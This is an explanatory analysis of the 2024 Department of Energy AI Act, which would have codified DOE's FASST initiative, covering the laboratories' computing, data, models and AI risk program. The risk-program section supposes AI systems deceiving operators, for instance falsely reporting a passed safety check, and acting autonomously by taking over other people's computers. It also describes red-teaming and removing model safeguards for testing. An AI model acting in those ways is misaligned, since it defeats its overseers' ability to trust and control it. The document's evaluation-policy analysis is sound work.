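# The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 and the attempt to write the FASST initiative into law

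## The national laboratories, the FASST initiative and what codifying it meant

The Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) was a United States Senate bill of 2024. Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia who chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, introduced it on 10 July 2024 with Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska. It would have required the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build and test advanced AI at its national laboratories. Two months before the bill was introduced, DOE had announced a plan to do this, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). The committee rewrote the bill and sent it to the full Senate on 21 November 2024. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), lists no action after the bill was placed on the Senate calendar that day. The Senate never voted on it,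 and the bill died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### An energy department with nuclear weapons

DOE's work extends beyond energy. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a mission that covers energy, environmental and nuclear problems, and it traces the department's history to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. After the war, Congress gave the bomb laboratories and factories to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1977 Congress merged that agency's successor with various federal energy offices to form DOE, which inherited the weapons work. That work now belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons.

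DOE has 17 national laboratories. The federal government owns them, but DOE pays contractors, typically universities, companies or partnerships of the two, to run most of them and employ the staff. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories and answer to the NNSA. Most of the others, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, do open science or energy research. The laboratories also run big instruments, such as particle accelerators and neutron sources, that outside scientists can apply to use.

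Counts of the laboratories' staff and user facilities vary. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) list over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and 34 user facilities, DOE's term for the shared instruments. The sponsors' press release, Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), lists over 70,000 people and 35 facilities. DOE officials used the lower staff figure in 2024.

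The supercomputers come from the weapons program too. Manchin reminded his colleagues in September 2024 that the Manhattan Project had relied on computational modeling. The need for computing grew after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing and had to judge the condition of its warheads largely by simulation and laboratory experiment. The NNSA does this through its Stockpile Stewardship Program, which includes a computing program with classified and unclassified machines. DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research, buys comparable supercomputers for scientists in general.

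By 2024 the laboratories had the world's two fastest supercomputers, according to Manchin's opening statement in *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing record. The two, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, are exascale machines, meaning they can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. Livermore expected a third, El Capitan, later that year.

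A senator who wanted the government to build its own AI would look to DOE because it had the computers, a great deal of scientific data that no company held, and staff with security clearances. The bill's definition of "Department" expressly includes the NNSA, so the program would have covered both the open and the secret parts of the organization.

### How FASST came about

FASST started at the laboratories. In the summer of 2022 they ran a series of workshops on AI, with guidance from the Office of Science and the NNSA. The write-up, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), updated a 2020 laboratory report called *AI for Science*. Carter, Feddema and colleagues, who made up its program committee, came from six laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories. They organized the report around six approaches:

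- surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations
- foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many tasks
- inverse design, which starts from a desired property and searches for a material that has it
- the design and control of complex engineered systems
- robotic laboratories
- AI that helps to write software

DOE staff took the report to Congress almost immediately. *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) described briefings that drew on the report, including one that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized for the whole Senate. DOE did not yet have an official position.

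The 2023 report described a scientific opportunity, but the laboratory scientists behind it were also looking for their next large project. DOE's $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which had produced Frontier and its sister supercomputers, was about to end, and a DOE advisory committee had warned that uncertainty over what came next might drive staff into the private sector. Rick Stevens, who ran the computing directorate at Argonne and was one of the report's lead organizers, told the Senate briefing that the AI effort could be several times the size of the exascale project.

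President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, gave DOE AI tasks that included work on testbeds (facilities for structured testing of new technology). On 7 May 2024, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI exposition in Washington. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, he asked the audience to imagine a counterpart of ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that the initiative would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in.

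Details were still scarce a month later, when *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, relied on what Stevens called a "sketch of a plan". He listed 11 possible foundation models, from particle physics to the electric grid, and estimated that each would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate it. He thought DOE would need about 2,000 more staff in all, but gave no cost estimate. Building the models might use all the time on both of the Office of Science's exascale computers.

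On 10 July, Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill to put FASST into law. Six days later, DOE published its fullest public description of the initiative, a roadmap, in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Even the roadmap left much about FASST undecided. On 6 September Fu signed a request for public comment in which the Department of Energy called FASST a "proposed" initiative and asked, among other things, what organizational structures it should consider. She used the same word when she testified to the Energy committee on 12 September. Comments were due on 11 November, ten days before the committee sent its version of the bill to the Senate.

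The bill's drafters kept the plan's four parts, which DOE called pillars, almost unchanged. Under the data pillar, DOE would gather the output of its instruments and research programs and prepare it for training AI models. Under the computing pillar, it would build energy-efficient supercomputers for AI and platforms for testing new hardware and software. The third pillar, trustworthy models, covered training foundation models for science, energy and national security and researching whether such models are safe and secure. The fourth, applications, covered adapting those models to particular jobs, such as finding new battery materials or running the grid.

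### Initiative, authorization, appropriation

FASST was an initiative, the executive branch's name for work it does with powers and money it already has. An agency can launch an initiative with a speech, then regroup staff, publish a roadmap and steer research grants towards the theme. But it cannot increase its own budget, and a later administration can drop the initiative without asking Congress. Stevens told DOE's advisory committee that the executive order had given DOE a mandate to pursue FASST's aims, but only with existing appropriations.

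That September, the Department of Energy (2024) announced $68 million in grants for 11 research projects on AI for science, several of them on foundation models. Only $20 million came from that fiscal year's funds, and the rest depended on what Congress would appropriate in later years.

An authorization is a law that creates a program, assigns duties to an agency, or caps what Congress may later spend on them. S. 4664 was an authorization bill. Codifying an initiative means establishing it in such a law, so that the executive branch cannot lawfully abolish it without another act of Congress. An authorization can set deadlines, name the responsible official and require reports, but it cannot provide funding.

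The introduced bill used the words "authorized to be appropriated" for $2.4 billion a year over five years, which means it would have authorized the funding without providing or allocating it. People often miss this distinction, and two accounts of the bill did. Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, correctly reported that FASST needed Congress to find the money, but also wrote that the bill itself would provide the $2.4 billion. The summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the bill as "allocating" the money. The committee later removed the figure from the bill.

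The money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency draw on the Treasury, usually for one fiscal year at a time. The U.S. Senate's energy spending bill for fiscal year 2025, *Making appropriations for energy and water development and related agencies* (2024), uses the distinctive operative phrase "the following sums are appropriated".

Separate committees write authorization and appropriations laws, and neither has to wait for the other. On 1 August 2024, while S. 4664 was still in the Energy committee, the Senate's appropriators recommended $100 million to implement FASST in *Senate Report 118-205*, which accompanied their spending bill. The Computing Research Association counted this as a new budget line in its *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). The $100 million was only a recommendation, and the spending bill, like S. 4664, did not become law.

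If only S. 4664 had passed, DOE would have been legally required to set up a large program but would have had to find the money in its existing budget. If only the spending bill had passed, DOE would have had up to a year of funding for FASST but no lasting instruction to continue it.

### How much was there to codify?

In the summer of 2024, FASST was not quite the working program, lacking only a statute, that the word "codify" suggests. It had a name, a roadmap, a set of workshop reports and a budget request. Accounts of the request differ. Axios quoted Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist, calling the $455 million in the president's budget a starting point for FASST; he thought the effort would need tens of billions over five years. FYI described the same $455 million as DOE's request for AI-related projects, 53% above what the department had spent in fiscal year 2023. This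 difference suggests that FASST did not yet have a budget separate from the rest of DOE's AI work.

However, DOE was already doing a lot of AI research. The 53% figure implies that it spent roughly $300 million in 2023, and the NNSA was already testing AI models for nuclear risks. DOE did not need S. 4664 to do AI research legally, because a law already in force, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, required the secretary of energy to run a "cross-cutting" AI research program. Counsel Stack's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program* reproduces the provision.

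But the new bill called for a single centralized program, which this earlier law had not produced. Both versions would have given the secretary 180 days to "establish" it, and the drafters wrote in their findings that DOE's existing AI capabilities would "jumpstart" it. The evidence suggests that they saw FASST as something still to be built from parts DOE had, and that the bill would largely have created it.

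Section 8 of the bill, by contrast, was codification in the ordinary sense. It would have written into law an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology, and DOE already had an office with almost exactly that name, directed by Fu.

The bill has two texts. Manchin and Murkowski filed the introduced text on 10 July 2024. The Energy committee sent the reported text, a full replacement, to the Senate on 21 November, and it appears in the later print of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The section numbers mostly match, but the letters near the end of section 4 differ, so "4(f)" is workforce training in one text and the annual report in the other.

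| Section | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Short title, findings, definitions | Same subjects |
| 4(a) | FASST program, its four components and a strategic plan | Same, plus the hiring of at least 500 researchers (moved from 4(f)) |
| 4(b) | At least eight AI research centers at national laboratories | Same subject |
| 4(c) | AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program | Same subject, longer list of risks |
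| 4(d) | Shared data, computing and tools | Same subject |
| 4(e) | Research security, cybersecurity, private partners | Same subjects, plus use of existing resources |
| 4(f) | Education and workforce | Annual report to Congress |
| 4(g) | Annual report to Congress | None |
| 4(h) | Authorization of $2.4 billion a year for five years | None |
| 5 | AI tools for federal permitting | Same subject, plus sharing of code and data with other agencies |
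| 6 | Rulemaking on computing tools for connecting power plants to the grid | Same subject |
| 7 | Report on data centers and their demand for electricity | Same subject, wider scope |
| 8 | Office of Critical and Emerging Technology | Same subject |
| 9 | None | Counterintelligence review of certain foreign visitors to the laboratories |

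## Computing, data and AI models at the national laboratories

Subsections (a), (b) and (d) of section 4 contain most of what S. 4664 would have required DOE to build. The secretary of energy would have had 180 days to establish the FASST program and three years to develop its models. The bill required at least eight research centers but set no start date for them or for the hiring.

The bill also required the secretary to write a strategic plan, again with no due date. The plan had to be consistent with two workshop reports from the national laboratories, the 2023 report and its 2024 companion, *AI for Energy*. So the laboratories that stood to receive the money had also written the documents Congress would have used to judge the plan.

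### The four components and the shared resources

DOE has plenty of scientific data, but most of it is not ready for training a model. A neutron source and a climate simulation produce data on different quantities in different formats, and somebody has to clean, label and convert it. The program's data component mostly covered this work. The secretary would have had to assemble large training sets from DOE's research and other open science, prepare separate data for testing the models, and write a plan for managing classified and unclassified data. The secretary could only have looked for partners to provide useful data from outside DOE, since the bill gave no power to require anyone to share it.

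The committee made this component more cautious. The U.S. Senate bill as introduced had the secretary "identifying, curating, and safely distributing" DOE datasets, and the reported version added "restricting" and "securing" to that list. It also added synthetic data (data that a simulation or another model generates), which DOE's supercomputers produce in bulk. Both versions mistakenly have the secretary distributing "sponsored research activities", presumably meaning the data from them.

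The computing component had five parts:

- testbeds for new hardware, software and algorithms
- energy-efficient hardware and software for "frontier AI systems"
- classified and unclassified supercomputers and AI platforms, using DOE-owned facilities
- the purchase of computers and other resources for training, evaluating and running models
- the screening of suppliers, so that DOE bought only from trusted ones

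The bill set no target for energy efficiency, and it did not define a trusted supplier or exclude any country. It referred only to "appropriate supplier screening tools available through the Department", so in practice DOE would have kept using whatever screening it already had.

The committee made two changes to this list. To the "early-stage" testbeds in the introduced text, which might include a rack of prototype chips, it added "application-stage" ones, such as a simulated control room where grid operators could try out a model before anyone connects it to the real grid. It also inserted the word "interoperable", without defining it, to describe both the frontier AI systems that DOE's infrastructure would support and the computers DOE would buy. The requirement could have had some practical effect, because Oak Ridge's newest AI machine uses AMD chips, Argonne's planned ones use Nvidia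 chips, and software tuned for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for the other.

The models component gave the secretary three years to develop "best-in-class" AI foundation models. The same deadline covered four other tasks: the underlying mathematics and computer science, AI defenses against threats such as attacks on infrastructure, research on AI risks, and ways to help agencies and companies use AI responsibly. A three-year limit makes more sense for a model than for "innovative concepts", which nobody can finish by a set date.

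The bill as introduced called for foundation models for open science (unclassified research that scientists can publish) and for national security, but not for energy. The committee added "applied energy", which means work on technologies such as reactors and solar power rather than basic physics.

For the applications component, developers would usually adapt those models by training them further on smaller, specialized datasets. The secretary was to work with companies, universities, other agencies and friendly international organizations to produce a "multitude" of adapted models.

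DOE's later grants suggest what kind of work this might have paid for. They are part of the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science program that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. In October 2026 DOE awarded $159 million to 12 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence", the department's current term for AI. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is to build a digital twin (a detailed running simulation) of its fusion demonstration device. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project on a shared platform for designing and running particle accelerators. Universities lead at least six of the 12 projects, whereas the bill required all of its centers to be inside national laboratories.

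Subsection (d) would have added tools for the whole research community. The secretary, after consulting experts, was to support seven kinds:

- data and knowledge bases for training
- benchmarks and competitions
- technologies that make training data cheaper to produce
- high-performance computing, including machines that combine AI with simulation
- AI joined to laboratory automation, such as "self-driving labs" where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out
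- tools for inverse design
- testbeds for AI that controls physical equipment

DOE has since started some of this work without the bill. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's page *The Genesis Mission* lists an American Science Cloud and a set of connected autonomous laboratories among the mission's core systems.

Finally, the secretary would have had to "hire and train not fewer than 500 new researchers", a quarter of the 2,000 extra staff Rick Stevens of Argonne thought DOE would need. The wording doesn't make clear who would have employed the 500, since contractors, not the secretary, employ most laboratory scientists.

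### Definitions that did not fit the program

Under both texts, a "foundation model" had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with more parameters can generally learn more, but cost more to train and run. A foundation model also had to be trained on broad data, learn mainly by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels) and apply across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would.

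The bill's definition of a foundation model evidently comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" in nearly the same words. The order used the danger condition to identify the models whose developers had to report to the government. The bill dropped "dual-use" from the name but kept the condition.

Section 4(a) would have required the secretary to build best-in-class foundation models for open science. Taken literally, the definition of a foundation model meant that these models had to be good at dangerous tasks or easily made so. A laboratory that built an excellent model and made it hard to misuse would not have met the requirement.

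Many useful scientific models would have fallen outside the bill's definition of a foundation model on other grounds. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model behind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has around 100 million parameters, hundreds of times too few to qualify. Stevens's list of 11 possible foundation models included one for particle physics, which would probably not be dangerous enough. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, is a borderline case. It has up to 40 billion parameters, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, to make misuse harder. If that precaution worked well enough, Evo 2 would not be a foundation model under the bill.

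On a more charitable reading, a very capable general science model might meet the danger condition whether or not anyone wanted it to, because a model that knows enough chemistry to help design a drug probably also knows enough to help design a poison. The secretary could also have built other kinds of model as "other AI technologies", which appears beside "foundation models" in the same clause. DOE would most likely have read the requirement sensibly. Still, the committee could have fixed the problem by deleting a line, and it left the definition unchanged.

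The definition of "frontier AI" has a different defect. Its general part covers research that "remains unexplored", including models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". A finished model cannot stay in that category for long, because it is itself an existing model. The other part covers any model with more than one trillion parameters, regardless of its capabilities.

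That number was already a poor guide in 2024. In 2021 Google had described the Switch Transformer, a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Its design, called mixture of experts, passes each piece of text through only a small part of the network, so a very large model can need fairly little computation to run. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the strongest downloadable models of its time, came out two weeks after the bill's introduction with 405 billion parameters, well under the threshold. A year later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a downloadable model with about a trillion parameters that uses only about 32 billion of them at a time.

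The lower threshold, "tens of billions" of parameters, is also out of date, because a model with 30 billion parameters now runs on a single high-end graphics chip and is no longer considered large. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so DOE could not have checked those models against either threshold from public information.

But an outdated threshold matters much less in this bill than it would in a regulatory one. The bill would not have required any company to report anything or get a license because its model passed a trillion parameters. Section 4 uses the term only to describe what DOE should aim its computers, research and training at. At worst, DOE could have trained a very large but mediocre model and reported it to Congress as frontier AI.

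The definition of "testbed" excludes almost nothing. It covers any platform, facility or environment where people can test technologies in a structured way, and the technologies listed range from AI models to instruments and "devices". A secure computer network or a stretch of power line would qualify. This breadth would have given DOE useful freedom, since testing a chip and testing a reactor control system require very different facilities. It would also have let DOE meet its duty to develop testbeds by relabeling facilities it already had.

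### One center, from application to working model

If the reported text had become law on 1 January 2025, the secretary would have had to establish the FASST program by 30 June. A national laboratory that wanted a center to develop AI for nuclear reactor materials might then have waited months or years for an invitation to apply, because the secretary could invite applications at any time. The secretary would also have decided what the applications had to contain.

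The secretary had to select the centers through a competition with merit review. The committee added two rules that gave our laboratory some help. Under the reported text, at least one center had to focus on the work of DOE's offices for renewable energy, fossil energy or nuclear energy, and the secretary had to consider geographic diversity. Both rules applied only "to the maximum extent practicable". The introduced text had neither rule, so the secretary could have given all eight centers to proposals in basic science and weapons work. Neither text set a maximum number of centers or stopped one laboratory from winning two.

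The winning laboratory would have had to appoint one of its own employees as the center's director and chief executive. The director would have had to bring in universities and companies and, under the reported text, DOE's user facilities. The center would then have set a research goal and drawn up a technical roadmap to reach it within seven years.

This does not match the three-year deadline for foundation models, which would have fallen on 1 January 2028. That deadline applied to the secretary, not the centers, so our center could have trained its first model in 2030 without breaking any rule, and the secretary could have met the deadline with models from elsewhere.

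The center would have needed data and computer time to train AI models, but the bill guaranteed neither. The center would have had to use "existing and emerging computing systems to the maximum extent practicable", so its scientists would probably have applied for hours on machines like Frontier, like other researchers. The bill as introduced set a minimum amount of yearly funding for each center, but the committee removed that provision.

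The bill would have fixed where the center was, how DOE chose it and how far ahead it could plan, but almost nothing about the models it trained. If the center had used its computing hours to train a model that predicts how alloys crack under radiation, section 4 would not have settled who owned the model, whether outsiders could download it, or what tests it had to pass first. The secretary would have had to develop "capabilities" to ensure that open-science models were released responsibly, but that requirement was not a rule about release. Engineers could then have adapted the model to a particular reactor design, and DOE would have described the work in its annual report to Congress. The bill had no penalty if the roadmap fell behind schedule.

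### Should the government own the computers?

The best argument for government-owned machines is that weapons designers work with classified data. They cannot send it to an ordinary commercial cloud, so they need computers inside secure facilities even if companies have better ones elsewhere. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own classified machine, Venado.

Another argument for buying supercomputers is that the government can insist on chips that handle both physics simulations and AI. If it only rents, it mostly gets what AI companies want. Simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while AI training works well with 8-bit numbers. Chip designers have followed the much larger AI market. Lux, the new AMD machine at Oak Ridge, can do about 60 times as many 8-bit training operations per second as 64-bit ones, based on specifications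 from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs it.

The drafters relied more on data, writing in the findings that DOE's "unrivaled" open and classified datasets were a unique asset for developing frontier models. This seems right for nuclear weapons data and plausible for the output of large instruments. However, it is an argument for controlling the data and keeping staff who understand it, and DOE could do both while renting computers.

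Critics of the idea can point out that industry is far ahead. OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs) in an Oracle data center, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), which summarizes a company press release. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, went on general sale through Oracle's cloud in October 2026.

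Pay is a similar problem. Contractors can pay laboratory staff more than the civil service scale allows, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing AI company. The bill would not have helped much. It proposed to build a workforce through training, grants, research opportunities, publicity about AI careers and new degree programs, which might produce more AI researchers but would not give good ones a reason to turn down a company's offer. Some people might still choose a laboratory for its mission, interesting data or job security.

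### The machines DOE announced in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, DOE announced a series of AI supercomputers with private partners.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Suppliers and terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD shares the investment and the computing time | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | HPE and AMD, by traditional procurement | Due in 2028 |
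| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle, with shared investment | Due in 2026, no public report of delivery |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle, with shared investment | No delivery date in the announcement |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | HPE and Nvidia | Planned |

Lux deserves the closest attention because it already exists. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) put combined public and private investment in the Lux and Discovery supercomputers at more than $1 billion, but did not break that figure down by machine or partner. DOE expected the new model to cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months, and expected Lux to be in service in early 2026.

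Lux took longer than DOE had planned. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, published while Lux was still under construction, gave October 2026 as the expected start for funded projects. Lux entered the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place on 16 November, about 13 months after it was announced. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. Lux was still ready much sooner than Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day and expects in 2028.

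OLCF operates Lux for DOE and reserves half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission. (A node is a unit of the computer; each one in Lux has eight GPUs.) The other half is for paid use, which DOE accepted in exchange for getting the machine quickly. AMD uses some of that half for its own development and testing and offers some to other customers, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, the equivalent of about 40 nodes running continuously. Neither DOE's announcement nor OLCF's page for users identifies the legal owner of the hardware.

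The Genesis Mission's share of Lux is equivalent to about 1,600 GPUs running around the clock. OpenAI had more than 60 times as many for GPT-6 Astra. The chips are different models, so the ratio is rough, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap. The objection that industry is far ahead is correct if the aim is to train the best general-purpose model.

Solstice would change this, at least on paper. Its 100,000 GPUs would put DOE at about the scale of OpenAI's Oracle cluster, though with chips already a generation old. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) said researchers would be able to train "new frontier models" for open science on both Argonne machines, and would get immediate use of Oracle's existing computers in the meantime. It gave no price and did not say how the partners would divide the computing time.

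Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* described Solstice as a second phase, after Equinox, with a power demand of 200 megawatts. That is roughly eight times what Frontier draws. Until DOE gives a date for Solstice and says who will pay for it, the project is weak evidence that the government can match industry. Argonne was also installing three smaller AI systems through an existing arrangement with Nvidia, HPE and the technology firm World Wide Technology, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*.

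The weapons laboratories have kept to the more familiar approach of using government-owned computers. NNSA (2026) described Mission and Vision as machines that Los Alamos is designing with HPE and Nvidia. The argument for government ownership is strongest for weapons work, and industry's lead matters least there, because nobody is proposing to run weapons simulations in a commercial data center.

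The laboratories may have trouble getting the chips they need. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reported that the November 2026 Top500 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, and linked this to AI data centers taking up new hardware. TOP500, which publishes the list, also called the turnover a historic low. The United States had the fastest machine when Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill, but it no longer does. These results are consistent with a chip shortage at the laboratories but do not prove one, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and many AI companies do not. Lux suggests that laboratories can still get several thousand current chips if they give the chipmaker something in return.

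By July 2026, the Genesis Mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 private companies, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Microsoft pledged $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years. Burt considered this very small next to the more than $5 billion in federal commitments that the White House science adviser announced that week. But for a research group that needs a few hundred GPUs for a month, credits like these may be more useful than a place in the queue for a supercomputer.

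S. 4664 would probably have allowed these arrangements. Both texts directed the secretary to seek private partners for all four components, and the committee added that the secretary should consider using existing public and private resources. The bill referred to "Department-owned" facilities, but a machine like Lux, which has company funding and is housed in a DOE building, seems to fit that description. The bill required competition for the centers but had no separate requirement for computer purchases, leaving those to ordinary procurement law. DOE's announcement described Discovery, but not Lux, as part of a competitive procurement.

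The models are the harder part. DOE could plausibly build the world's best model for a narrow purpose such as predicting the behavior of plasma in a fusion device, because it has the data and the physicists and would not need 100,000 GPUs. But the bill defined a foundation model as one with broad application and tens of billions of parameters, which would have pushed DOE towards the kind of model in which companies have the largest lead. The applications component would have let DOE adapt other people's models as well as its own, which suits what the laboratories have today much better. If the bill had passed in the last days of 2024, the deadline for best-in-class models would now be about a year away, and Lux would be the only machine in the table known to be running.

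## The program to evaluate and reduce AI risks

Section 4(c) would have required the secretary of energy to run a "comprehensive program" to "evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI, which the bill called the AI risk program. The program would have covered other people's AI systems as well as the models DOE would build under section 4(a). The subsection stated this duty in one sentence, and the rest of it covered a taxonomy of the risks DOE would work on.

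### The duty and the five officials

To evaluate a model, testers give it tasks and record what it can do. They often use red-teaming, in which they play an attacker trying to get something harmful out of the model. "Mitigate" is vaguer. It might mean training a filter that blocks questions about weapons, advising a company on how to retrain its model, or fixing a power plant's software before somebody uses AI to attack it. Neither text of the bill listed any mitigation work, so the secretary would have chosen which work to do.

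The program had to be "consistent with the missions of the Department". This probably ruled out testing hiring software for bias or medical chatbots for bad advice. But DOE's missions include national security, so the program could still have covered many risks. The secretary had 180 days to establish FASST, which included the risk program, but the bill set no separate deadline for the program or the taxonomy.

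The bill would have required the energy secretary to consult the secretaries of homeland security, defense and commerce, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but the energy secretary could have ignored their advice. All except the commerce secretary run security or intelligence organizations. The list left out the Department of Health and Human Services, which has much of the government's expertise on infectious disease, even though the taxonomy had to cover biological threats.

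### Nine risks

The introduced text required the taxonomy to cover at least seven risks, and the committee added two. The bill described each risk as an ability of AI. It gave no examples, so those in the table are only illustrations.

| Item | Ability of AI | Illustration | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Generating information at a given classification level | A model combines published papers and reaches a conclusion that the government keeps secret | Both |
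| (ii) | Helping to generate nuclear weapons information | A model solves a design problem for someone building a bomb | Both |
| (iii) | Helping to generate chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure or energy threats | A model explains how to make a nerve agent | Both, reworded |
| (iv) | Helping to generate malware and other serious cyber threats | A model writes a program that disables a water plant's controls | Both, reworded |
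| (v) | Undermining public trust in AI or in national security | A model produces fake footage of a reactor accident | Both |
| (vi) | Deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise opposing their goals | A model reports that a safety check passed when it failed | Both |
| (vii) | Acting autonomously, with little human involvement, against human intentions | A model told to finish a job faster takes over other people's computers | Both |
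| (viii) | Being vulnerable to data compromise by malicious hackers | An attacker extracts confidential grid data from a model trained on it | Reported only |
| (ix) | Being vulnerable to other emerging or unforeseen risks | Whatever the secretary decides | Reported only |

Much of this list is about people misusing AI. Deception and autonomous action are different, because they can cause harm that nobody wanted. Researchers call the work of preventing such harm alignment, which the bill defined as research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". Outside its definitions, the bill used the word only once, in section 4(a)'s list of research topics. DOE would therefore have had to study alignment under section 4(a) and test for failures of alignment under section 4(c), and the bill did nothing to connect the two.

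The definition also leaves unclear whose intentions count. A model that refuses to write malware opposes its user's goals, so if the user is its "human operator", the refusal falls under item (vi), as does lying about a safety check. DOE's taxonomy would have had to distinguish the refusal from the lie, perhaps by treating the company that runs the model as the operator.

The bill also needed to be clearer about the word "assist", because it set no baseline for judging how much a model helps. A model that explains nuclear fission at textbook level assists a would-be bomb maker a little, but so does a library. Evaluators therefore usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

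The committee's two additions concern AI's vulnerability to attack, which fits poorly in a list of abilities. Item (ix) covers only new vulnerabilities, so a newly discovered way for AI to hurt people would fall outside it. That gap hardly matters in practice, because both texts made the list a minimum and let the secretary add anything relevant to DOE's missions.

Some of the committee's smaller edits might have mattered more. It extended the taxonomy to datasets, which makes sense because a collection of pathogen genomes can be dangerous before anyone trains a model on it. In item (iii) it replaced "energy security threats or hazards" with "other economic, security, or energy threats", which could cover almost anything that harms the economy. In item (iv) it added "tactics, techniques, and procedures", the cybersecurity term for how attackers work, so a model that planned a break-in without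 writing any malware would clearly have counted.

### A model suspected of helping hackers

Neither text required a company to submit a model, share its own test results, or notify DOE that a model existed. Neither set a threshold for which models to test or for what test result would be a concern. Section 4(c) covered "artificial intelligence systems" of any size, so the definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier AI" did not apply. The bill set no schedule for testing models before or after release. A bad result had no legal consequence. The annual report to Congress had to describe each program's "findings", so a bad result should have reached Congress eventually, but no rule covered whether the public or the model's developer would see it.

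Some of these gaps are defensible. Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, as the bill's own trillion-parameter figure did, and a company may be more open with a tester who cannot punish it. The lack of guaranteed access to models is harder to defend, because evaluators cannot test them without it.

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and a security firm that tried an early version warns DOE that the model is good at breaking into industrial control systems. This risk clearly falls under item (iv). DOE's options would then depend mostly on how it could get access to the model.

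If the company has published the model for download, DOE needs no permission beyond the license. It can run the model on its own machines, remove the safeguards with extra training, and test it on a simulated utility network. If the company only sells access over the internet, DOE can open an account like any other customer, but the company can watch the tests and close the account, and DOE sees only the version with the safeguards on. If the company has not released the model, DOE can only ask the company for access.

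A company might agree to a week of testing if DOE promises not to publish the results. Section 4(e) would have required the secretary to protect information that companies submitted, "consistent with applicable laws", but this would have added little to the existing protection for trade secrets.

If the testers found that the model could take over the simulated network in an afternoon, DOE could tell the company, warn utilities, brief the five officials, and work on defenses under section 4(a). It could also recommend new legislation in its annual report. But it could not have delayed the model's release without the company's cooperation or action by another agency with its own legal powers.

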